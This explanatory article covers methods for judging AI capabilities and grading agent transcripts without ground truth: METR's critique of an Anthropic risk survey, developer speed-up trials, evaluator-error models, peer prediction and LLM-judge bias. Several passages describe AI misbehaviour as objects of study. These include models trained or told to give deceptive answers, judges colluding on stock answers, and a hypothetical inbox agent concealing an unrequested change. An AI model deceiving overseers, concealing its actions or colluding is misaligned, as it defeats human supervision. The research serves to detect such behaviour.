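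The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as people who thought it was 45%, although 45% would be alarming in an argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Surveying more people would not have solved this, because they would have had the same options. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

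The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, one of the capability and safeguard levels in Anthropic's safety policy, and the introduction described the survey as a main input on "ruling out" that level for AI research. A label in the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems minor compared with those in the answer options, but recommended neutral wording.

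Five of the sixteen employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer. The other fifteen employees all ended up below 50%.

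Delphi and IDEA also let people revise their answers, but they give everyone the chance. Contacting only those with worrying answers corrects misunderstandings that made the risk look too high, but not those that made it look too low. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the employees.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR's own experiments had also led it to doubt that employees could give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work.

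### Misjudging one's own speed-up

In 2025, METR published a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI tools. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, an article about the trial, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time.

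The developers had done the work themselves and knew the projects well, but they did each task only one way, so they couldn't observe how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. The trial could estimate the difference because it randomly assigned many tasks to be done with or without AI, whereas an employee answering a survey has to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI.

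The result applies to tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Among those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. AI may have been saving time by then, but both intervals include zero.

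METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks.

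Surveys are easier to run, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, a researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but gain little from it.

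Two of the value questions were meant to give equivalent answers but didn't, so careful definitions had not removed all ambiguity. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public results of the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample wasn't representative.

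METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to discount their impressions, which is what feedback on seed questions should teach people to do. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but can't test it with the survey. It recommends that AI companies define value more carefully and ask managers or people who study productivity for estimates.

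### How fast AI research is accelerating

METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic. According to passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It "would not be surprised" if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

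This range is easy to confuse with another in the report. Anthropic combines benchmark results into an index of its models' capabilities, and METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval comes from a statistical fit to the scores, whereas the range from 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement after considering the index, other internal data and the interviews. The newsletter calls this range a confidence interval, but METR attached no probability to it, so even a true value of 3.5 would not show how badly calibrated it was.

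Drawing the conclusion from the index required several judgements. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers can be checked, and progress on those may not carry over to vaguer work. The result also depends on the baseline. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, METR warned that it might overstate the acceleration if Anthropic's earlier growth had been unusually slow. If normal growth had been 20% faster than the earlier rate, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. METR also warned that it might understate the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen further.

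The team also had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. It was significantly uncertain about this and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but hard to interpret. People can finish their own tasks much faster while the company still waits for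 experiments to run, and the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt the self-reports. The earlier estimate of about 6 would presumably also be consistent with a doubling, so these numbers do little to narrow the range of possible speedups in overall progress.

The METR team did not fully agree on the result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements and uncertainty, and the German translation attributes the estimate of a doubling to most of the staff on the project. Listing each person's private range, with a stated probability, would show whether estimates ranged from 1.8 to 2.2 or from 1.3 to 3. It would also let others score the estimates if better evidence appeared.

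Anthropic's redactions make such information more important. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. His agreement provides some support, but it isn't an independent check because he and METR were judging much of the same evidence.

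Uncertainty about the pace matters most when a company's policy depends on a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Seed questions for AI

Cooke's method could help here if researchers had suitable seed questions. METR's 2025 trial would have provided a good one. Before publication, an organiser could have asked experts for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the change in completion time. An expert whose range ran from 40% less time to 10% less would have missed the actual result. Ten such trials, covering different kinds of work, would give each expert a score on questions much closer to AI acceleration than questions about general knowledge or benchmark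 results.

But a seed question needs a reliable answer, and METR's second trial shows how hard it has become to get one. An organiser who treated its estimate that tasks took 4% less time with AI as the truth might penalise an expert who had correctly predicted a larger speed-up. As people become less willing to work without AI, researchers lose the comparison group they need to identify which experts judge its effects well.

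Rare disasters are even harder to estimate. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. They estimated the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first as things stood and then under specified conditions. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which most of the panel expected to happen years later than it did. Adding safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders lowered the estimate to 0.4%.

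Asking about the same event under different conditions lets a policymaker compare the effect of the safeguards with their cost. But medians don't show how widely the specialists disagreed. If half the panel had said 0.1% and the other half 3%, a median between the two would match nobody's estimate.

Later events also cannot show within a useful time which estimate was better. If the annual probability is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still about 86%. A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Even if an epidemic did occur, it would not prove the higher estimate right. Seed questions could at least identify specialists whose ranges are usually too narrow, though most of the questions would have to be about more common events.

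## Estimating evaluators' quality and rewarding honesty without the truth

Cooke's method weights experts by their record on seed questions, whose answers are known. If the company has only graded inbox transcripts and no seed questions, it can learn about an evaluator only from how her grades relate to other people's. Statistical models use these relations to estimate each evaluator's accuracy, and payment schemes use them to reward honest grading.

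### Estimating grades and error rates together

The company knows neither the true grades nor how often each evaluator errs. It could count each evaluator's errors if it had the true grades, or work out the most probable true grades if it had the error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with medical records. They solved it by starting from a rough guess at the true answers, then alternately estimating the error rates and the true answers.

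Suppose four evaluators grade seven transcripts as serious (S) or minor (M). The rough guess for each transcript is the share of evaluators who called it serious.

| Transcript | A | B | C | D | Starting probability of "serious" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | S | S | S | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | S | S | S | M | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 3 | M | M | M | M | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4 | M | M | M | S | 0.25 | 0.05 |
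| 5 | M | M | S | M | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 6 | S | S | M | S | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 7 | S | S | M | M | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The starting probabilities add up to 3.5, so an estimated half of the seven transcripts are serious. Evaluator A called transcripts 1, 2, 6 and 7 serious, and their probabilities add up to 3. A therefore gives an S to an estimated 3/3.5, or 86%, of serious transcripts. The probabilities that these four transcripts are minor add up to 1, so A gives an S to an estimated 1/3.5, or 29%, of minor ones. By these estimates, A is three times as likely to give an S to a serious transcript as to a minor one, and one-fifth as likely to give an M. B's grades are identical, so B gets the same figures. C and D are less informative. Each is twice as likely to give an S to a serious transcript as to a minor one, and 0.6 times as likely to give an M.

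These ratios then update the guess about each transcript. The evaluators split evenly on transcript 7, and serious and minor transcripts are equally common at the start, so the odds are

$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 3.24$$

which is a probability of 76%. The new probabilities give new error rates, which give new probabilities. A second round raises transcript 7 to 97%, and the analyst continues until the numbers stop changing.

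The method can make good use of an evaluator whose errors are consistent. If she always gives a 2 when the true grade is 3, her 2 is strong evidence of a 3. But on the 0 to 4 scale, the model has to estimate 25 probabilities for each evaluator, one for each combination of true grade and given grade. Some grades seldom occur, so a few dozen transcripts are far too few to estimate them all.

### Separating the evaluator from the item

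The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre published in 1989, needs far fewer numbers. It gives one value to each transcript, one to each evaluator and one to each criterion, and it predicts how likely an evaluator is to give grade $k$ rather than the grade below it:

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_{\text{transcript}} - \lambda_{\text{evaluator}} - \delta_{\text{criterion}} - \tau_k$$

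The last term, $\tau_k$, measures how hard it is to reach grade $k$ from the grade below. Suppose a transcript has a value of 1.5, the disclosure criterion 0.2, and the step from 2 to 3 a value of 0.8. For an evaluator with $\lambda = 0.5$, the sum is 0, so a 3 is as likely as a 2. For an evaluator with $\lambda = -0.5$, the sum is 1, so a 3 is $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely as a 2. The measurement literature calls $\lambda$ the evaluator's severity because a higher $\lambda$ lowers grades. High grades on the inbox scale mean serious breaches, so a more "severe" evaluator there is one who treats breaches as less serious.

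The company can use these estimates to correct a transcript's grade for differences between evaluators. This works only if evaluators grade some of the same transcripts. If A grades all of Monday's transcripts and B grades all of Tuesday's, higher grades on Tuesday could come from worse behaviour or from the change of evaluator, and no model can separate the two.

The estimates are also relative. Adding 1 to the estimate for every transcript and every evaluator leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a panel that underrates every breach looks the same as an accurate panel with milder transcripts. The standard model assumes that an evaluator shifts every grade by the same amount, so it needs an extra term to represent an evaluator who is hard on concealment and easy on everything else.

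### Giving each judge its own discrimination

Rasch's equation lets evaluators differ in how high they grade but not in how well they tell items apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add this second kind of difference to the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. The probability that judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

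$$P_k(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' qualities and $\gamma_k$ is the judge's discrimination. In one panel of eight judges, the highest estimate of $\gamma$ was 3.511, for a Kimi model, and the lowest was 0.046, for a version of DeepSeek-R1. If two models are 0.5 apart, the Kimi judge should prefer the better one 85% of the time and the DeepSeek judge 51% of the time. The DeepSeek judge's verdicts then hardly affect the ranking.

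Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale or direction of the quality scores. Doubling every $\gamma$ and halving every quality gives the same predictions. Reversing the signs of every $\gamma$ and every quality also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it reverses the ranking. Xu and colleagues settle the direction by requiring every $\gamma$ to be positive, which assumes that no judge tends to prefer the worse answer.

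They tested the method on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using ten models as judges. The method's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 when every judge counted equally. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, as most people at the time would have expected. But GPT-4's estimated quality was 0.728 and the runner-up's was 0.725, with 95% intervals more than 0.4 wide, so the data don't show which of the two was better.

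In another test, with six weaker and two stronger judges, the method raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. This comparison favours the method, because the reference was its own ranking from the full data. The simulations are better evidence because the true quality is known. When judges differed in discrimination and the analysis ignored it, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true quality less and less often as data accumulated, because they narrowed around estimates that stayed wrong.

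### Judges that share a mistake

All three models assume that evaluators' errors are independent once the true qualities are known. In the table of seven transcripts, A and B always agreed, and the model estimated that both were accurate. If B is a copy of A, its grade adds no information. Leaving B out of the calculation for transcript 7 lowers the odds from 3.24 to 1.08, a probability of about 52%, which is still close to a tie.

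In a larger invented example, 20 of 100 transcripts contain serious breaches, 30 are long but harmless, and 50 are short and harmless. Three judges built on the same language model catch every breach but also grade every long transcript as a serious breach. Two people read carefully, but each misgrades a random 10% of the transcripts.

| Evaluators | Transcripts they get right | Accuracy that Dawid and Skene's method estimates |
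|---|---|---|
| Three related judges | 70% | 100% |
| Two careful people | 90% | 66% |

The method looks for the set of true grades that best explains the pattern of agreement. If the judges made independent errors, they would almost never all be wrong on the same 30 transcripts, so the method grades those transcripts as serious. It then rates the two people as careless, even though they correctly call most of those transcripts harmless. Grading another 1,000 transcripts would only strengthen this result.

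Real panels are less extreme, but the nine model judges described earlier also tended to make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work, recommend judges from several model families, and warn that $\gamma$ measures how sharply a judge distinguishes models along the estimated ranking, which may be wrong. If the company in the invented example knew or suspected that three of its judges were related, it could count them as one evaluator, and the two people would then usually outvote it on the long transcripts. Comparing the judges' grades with established grades on a few dozen transcripts would reveal the error directly.

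### What judges' scores can and cannot reveal about a ranking

Suppose the company wants only to rank several agents by how well they behave, and has unlimited transcripts. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when the judges' scores are enough to do this. They assume that a judge makes each kind of error at the same rate whichever agent it grades, and that it gives the lowest score less often as the true grade rises. They don't need the judges' errors to be independent, because they use only how often each judge gives each score to each agent.

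With two possible grades, one such judge is enough to identify the ranking. Suppose a judge flags 45% of agent X's transcripts as breaches and 35% of agent Y's. If the judge catches 70% of real breaches and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, X breaches its instructions 50% of the time and Y 30%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, the figures are 25% and about 8%. The company cannot tell which pair of error rates is right, but X is worse either way. The researchers also proved a version for judges that may favour their own output, which needs at least two judges and four agents and ignores the scores judges give themselves.

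With three or more grades, the ranking may be impossible to recover even from unlimited data. Suppose a judge gives these scores to 100 transcripts from each agent:

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Mean if the judge is always right | Mean if it gives half of the true 2s a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 20 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Agent Y | 35 | 35 | 30 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

The last column assumes that the judge gives a 1 to half of the transcripts that deserve a 2. X's 20 scores of 2 then imply that 40 transcripts deserved a 2, which leaves 40 true 1s and 20 true 0s, for a mean of 1.20. Y would have 60 true 2s, 5 true 1s and 35 true 0s. The scores are consistent with both an accurate judge, in which case X behaves worse, and a judge reluctant to give a 2, in which case Y does.

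The simplex in the title is the set of all ways to divide 100% among the grades. For two grades, it is a line. The judge's error rates fix two points on the line, and every agent lies between them. Moving the points changes the distances but not the agents' order. For three grades, the simplex is a triangle, and moving the judge's three points can change which agent ranks higher. Rankings are safer when agents' scores are far apart, because fewer positions of the points are then possible.

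Reducing the 0–4 scale to a single question, such as whether a transcript deserves at least a 3, can still violate the assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every agent. A judge will mistake a 2 for a 3 more often than it will a 0, so it will raise more false alarms for an agent with many 2s than for one with many 0s. Error rates can also vary with transcript length. If two agents breach their instructions equally often, a judge that raises more false alarms on long transcripts will rank the one with longer transcripts as worse.

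Since the data alone can't settle the matter, Vossler and colleagues state their assumptions about the judges as probabilities and check how much the ranking depends on them. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with right and wrong answers, their rankings correlated at 0.82 with the true ones, against 0.72 for averaging the judges' scores. Their 95% intervals contained the true rank 85% of the time. On Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems scored on three levels, the intervals contained it only 56% of the time, but this rose to 90% when they allowed the judges' error rates to vary a lot between models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU Pro, the version that corrects for self-preference ranked models slightly worse than the simple average did, at 0.822 against 0.834.

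### Paying evaluators to be honest

The models so far treat the grades as given. But evaluators may also skim the transcripts, or give the grade they think the company wants. If the correct grades were known, the company could pay for accuracy. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, instead proposed peer prediction, which pays an evaluator according to how well her grade predicts another evaluator's.

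Suppose 20% of honest grades are "serious". When one evaluator finds a transcript serious, a second agrees 60% of the time. When the first finds it minor, the second calls it serious 10% of the time. The organiser turns each grade into the matching forecast about the second evaluator, called the peer, and pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual grade:

| Evaluator's grade | Forecast that the peer says "serious" | Payment if the peer says "serious" | Payment if the peer says "minor" |
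|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 60% | ln 0.6 = −0.51 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 |
| Minor | 10% | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 |

An evaluator who finds the transcript serious expects −0.67 for saying so and −1.42 for saying "minor". One who finds it minor expects −0.33 for honesty and −0.88 for lying. Both do better by being honest, provided that the peer is honest. The organiser can add a constant to the payments so that nobody loses money. Paying for agreement alone would not always reward honesty. If peers agreed on serious transcripts only 40% of the time, an evaluator who found a transcript serious would match her peer more often by saying "minor".

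The organiser needs to know the 60% and the 10% beforehand, which is a lot to ask when nobody knows the truth. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed this requirement by asking each person for a prediction as well as an answer. An evaluator grades the transcript and estimates what share of the others will give each grade. Her score for choosing grade $k$ is

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

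where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave grade $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, and $y_j$ is her own prediction for grade $j$. The sum rewards accurate predictions, and $\alpha$ sets how much they count. The first part rewards grades that are more common than people predicted. If 30% say "serious" and the average prediction was 15%, each of them earns ln(0.30/0.15) = ln 2, or about 0.69.

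This encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose those who find the transcript serious expect 40% of people to agree with them, while those who find it minor expect only 10% to call it serious. If 30% of people are in the first group, the geometric mean of the predictions is about 15%. An evaluator in that group thinks 40% is right and the others' predictions are too low, so she expects "serious" to be more common than predicted. An evaluator who finds the transcript minor thinks the first group has overestimated "serious", so he expects "minor" to be more common than predicted. An evaluator can therefore earn a good score without holding the majority view.

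*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. It reports that the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and that people whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims. The researchers could check honesty because they knew which items were invented, but the scoring never used that information.

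However, the truth serum rewards honest answers even when they are wrong. If every evaluator sincerely believes that long transcripts are worse, it will reward them for saying so. It also requires a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, so a panel of four evaluators is too small. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012.

### Agreeing to say nothing

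Evaluators can agree on an answer and skip the reading. In the peer prediction example, honest evaluators score −0.39 on average, while two evaluators who always say "minor" score higher, at −0.11 each time. Both strategies are equilibria, meaning that neither evaluator gains by changing strategy alone.

Later mechanisms remove the reward for constant answers by comparing grades across several transcripts. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed one in 2013 that rewards agreement on the same transcript and subtracts agreement on different transcripts. With the figures above, honest evaluators agree 84% of the time on the same transcript and 68% on different ones, so they earn 0.16. Evaluators who always say "minor" agree 100% of the time on both, so they earn nothing. Yuqing Kong's 2019 mechanism goes further by making honesty the best strategy whatever the others do, and it needs only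 a small number of transcripts.

These proofs assume that evaluators have nothing to coordinate on except their own impressions of each item. Suppose half of the transcripts have more than 100 steps, and two evaluators agree to call exactly those serious. Their ratings match 100% of the time on the same transcript and 50% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.50, three times as much as honest evaluators. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown made this criticism in 2016 and argued for checking a few items against the truth and paying according to those. Model judges with similar training may all use length as a cue without any agreement to do so, and the payment would reinforce the habit.

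### Tests with language models

A payment means something to a language model only if developers train the model on it, or if the model reasons about how to raise its score. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did the training. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is before and after it sees another's. The participant whose answer it saw earns the improvement:

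$$\ln P(\text{other's answer} \mid \text{participant's answer}) - \ln P(\text{other's answer})$$

The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often anticipate other people's mistakes, while a wrong or empty answer is little help in predicting a right one.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary model judges with 0.135 billion and 7 billion parameters worked less well when they supplied the training signal instead. The questions came from existing tests, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the result.

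A separate experiment measured how well the scores distinguished models told to deceive from the same models told to be honest. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. It takes roughly twice as much computing time as an ordinary judge.

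This is encouraging for a company that has to supervise models stronger than its judges, but the set-up was favourable. Only one of the four participants in the training experiment had instructions to deceive, so there were honest answers to predict. The researchers leave open the problem of collusion, which could be serious. An expert that has just read a sentence can predict a repeat of it much more easily, so participants that all give the same stock answer would probably score well. The guarantee also applies to models that share background beliefs, although the researchers proved an approximate version for a large and varied group. The test questions had right answers, so it's unclear how well the method would work for judging how serious a breach is.

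Other tests have used written reviews, which are closer to graded judgements. In 2025, Shengwei Xu, Yuqing Kong and colleagues presented GEM, which scores a review by how much it reveals about other reviews of the same work. Its scores agreed with human scores about as well as GPT-4o's judgements did, and were harder to inflate by rephrasing or padding. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, are more sceptical of scores based on next-word prediction, because "I don't know" is rare in text and can score below a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues' scores may have a related weakness, since an honest "I don't know" barely helps predict anyone else's answer. Wu and Hartline instead compare the points in a student's review with those in an instructor's, which again requires a reference.

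### Disagreement that is not error

When an evaluator gives a 2 and the estimated truth is 3, Dawid and Skene's method counts an error. But the user's word "suggest" can be read in two ways, and a 2 is right under one of them. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They propose asking evaluators to mark every rating they consider reasonable (a "response set"), because people and models with the same view of a case may still pick different answers when they can pick only one.

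Suppose people have to say whether an ambiguous transcript shows a breach, and 30% say yes. Of the 70% who say no, three in ten would also have accepted yes. Then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30, or 51%, consider "breach" a reasonable verdict. Two model judges each grade the transcript many times:

| | Says "breach" when forced to choose | Also accepts "breach" after saying no | Accepts "breach" in total |
|---|---|---|---|
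| People | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Judge 1 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Judge 2 | 20% | 40% | 52% |

Judge 1 matches people perfectly on the forced choice. But if the company reviews every transcript that at least half of evaluators could reasonably call a breach, Judge 2, not Judge 1, makes the same decision as people.

Guerdan and colleagues studied this on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or a comment toxic, with nine commercial models as judges. Choosing a judge by its agreement with people's single answers gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. In the summary fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Guerdan and colleagues report that choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

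Only the models gave both single answers and response sets. The existing datasets contained only people's single answers, so the researchers simulated people's response sets under different assumptions about how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They based the range of assumptions on the models, which differed widely, with estimates from 0.10 to 0.53 on fluency. The study therefore shows that the choice of judge can change a lot if people resemble these models, but it doesn't show how much the choice changes with real people.

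The remedy needs fairly little extra data. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. A company can also write the missing instruction into the task, for example by adding a "maybe" option or by stating that "suggest" leaves the decision with the user. This makes the grades agree by settling the question in advance, but people who read the word differently may think the company settled it wrongly.

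## Severity, halo and bunching: biases within one round of grading

Evaluators may disagree about the inbox agent because the request is ambiguous. They may also have habits that affect every transcript they grade. One may give low grades throughout, while another avoids both ends of the scale.

### Severity

Suppose evaluators A and B grade five agents, and B always gives one grade lower than A. The company withdraws access from any agent graded 3 or above.

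| Agent | Grade from A | Grade from B | Loses access under A | Loses access under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| R | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| S | 2 | 1 | No | No |
| T | 1 | 0 | No | No |

Both evaluators rank the agents in the same order, but three agents lose access under A and only one under B. The gap between their scores changes the decision for Q and R because A gives them exactly a 3. If A had given both a 2, the same gap would have changed neither decision, so the number of decisions it changes depends on how many cases lie close to the threshold.

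If two evaluators grade the same transcripts, comparing their average grades shows how much more severe one is than the other, without any ground truth. If they share only some transcripts, the many-facet Rasch model can estimate the difference, but neither method shows which evaluator is right.

The gaps between model judges can be very large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Essays can earn up to 200 points on each of five criteria, in steps of 40, for a maximum of 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and rules of analysis before collecting data, although no outside body certified the date.

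On average, the most lenient model scored the essays 30 points above the human scores and the strictest scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. The table shows four of the twelve models.

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
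| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, so they didn't show how far apart the judges were. Opus had the highest correlation, but Nova's scores were much closer to the human scores. Severity accounts for all of Nova's advantage. If each judge's average matched the human average, the typical error would be about 158 points for Opus and 163 for Nova.

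The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and the data don't show who gave them, so they are a weak standard for deciding whether a judge is too strict. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on the human scores, because it compares the judges with each other.

Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays, each scored by two trained people. The two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, whereas those of the strictest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of eleven models will naturally be further apart than two people, but even measured by standard deviation, the models varied about 8 to 15 times as much. Training probably explains part of this difference, because the models had only a written guide.

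A judge's severity also depends on the rubric. In the audit, rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order from lenient to strict (rank correlation 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed the order more (0.56). A severity correction that works for one rubric may therefore fail for another.

The usual remedy is to have people score some anchor essays, measure the average gap between the judge's scores and theirs, and subtract it from all the judge's scores. With ten anchors, the typical error, averaged over all the judges, fell from 191 points to 167. With 100 anchors, it fell to 160, so the first ten gave about three-quarters of the benefit. Averaging repeated runs of the same judge doesn't remove the gap, because every run is too strict or too lenient by about the same amount.

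Even after correction, the scores were not accurate enough for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had passing human scores but were failed by the model Nova Lite. Correction with 100 anchors cut this share to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were therefore still misclassified, judging by the human scores.

### Halo

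Halo, in which an impression of one criterion affects the scores on others, can also push a case over a threshold. Suppose an inbox agent makes a reversible change that the request neither asked for nor ruled out, then conceals it. Under the rubric, this deserves 2 for authority, 2 for reversibility and 4 for disclosure, which gives a weighted average of 2.5. An evaluator annoyed by the concealment might give 3, 3 and 4 instead. The average rises to 3.25 and the agent loses its access, although the evidence about authority and reversibility is the same.

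Scores on different criteria can correlate strongly without halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to predict each score and examined the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores. Residuals correlate when a judge who scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its argument higher than predicted, which suggests halo. On the Portuguese essays, this correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

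The pre-registered comparison suggested that models had more halo than trained people, whose average was 0.15. But the human figure came from the English essays, so the two groups had scored different texts on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had eleven models score two sets of the English essays on the same criteria as the people, and analysed everyone together. The result reversed:

| Essays | Median of the models | Range of the models | The two human raters |
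|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The second comparison is fairer, but the same people's figures were only 0.00 to 0.26 when the analysis left out the models. The joint analysis may give higher figures because the eleven models largely determine each essay's estimated quality. A person who likes an essay more than the models do would then score it above the prediction on every criterion, which looks like halo even if she judged each criterion separately. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges running the second comparison only after seeing the first result.

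The evidence for a remedy is better. In a test with six cheaper models and 125 essays, scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. As with the interference between criteria described earlier, separate calls make the scores more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

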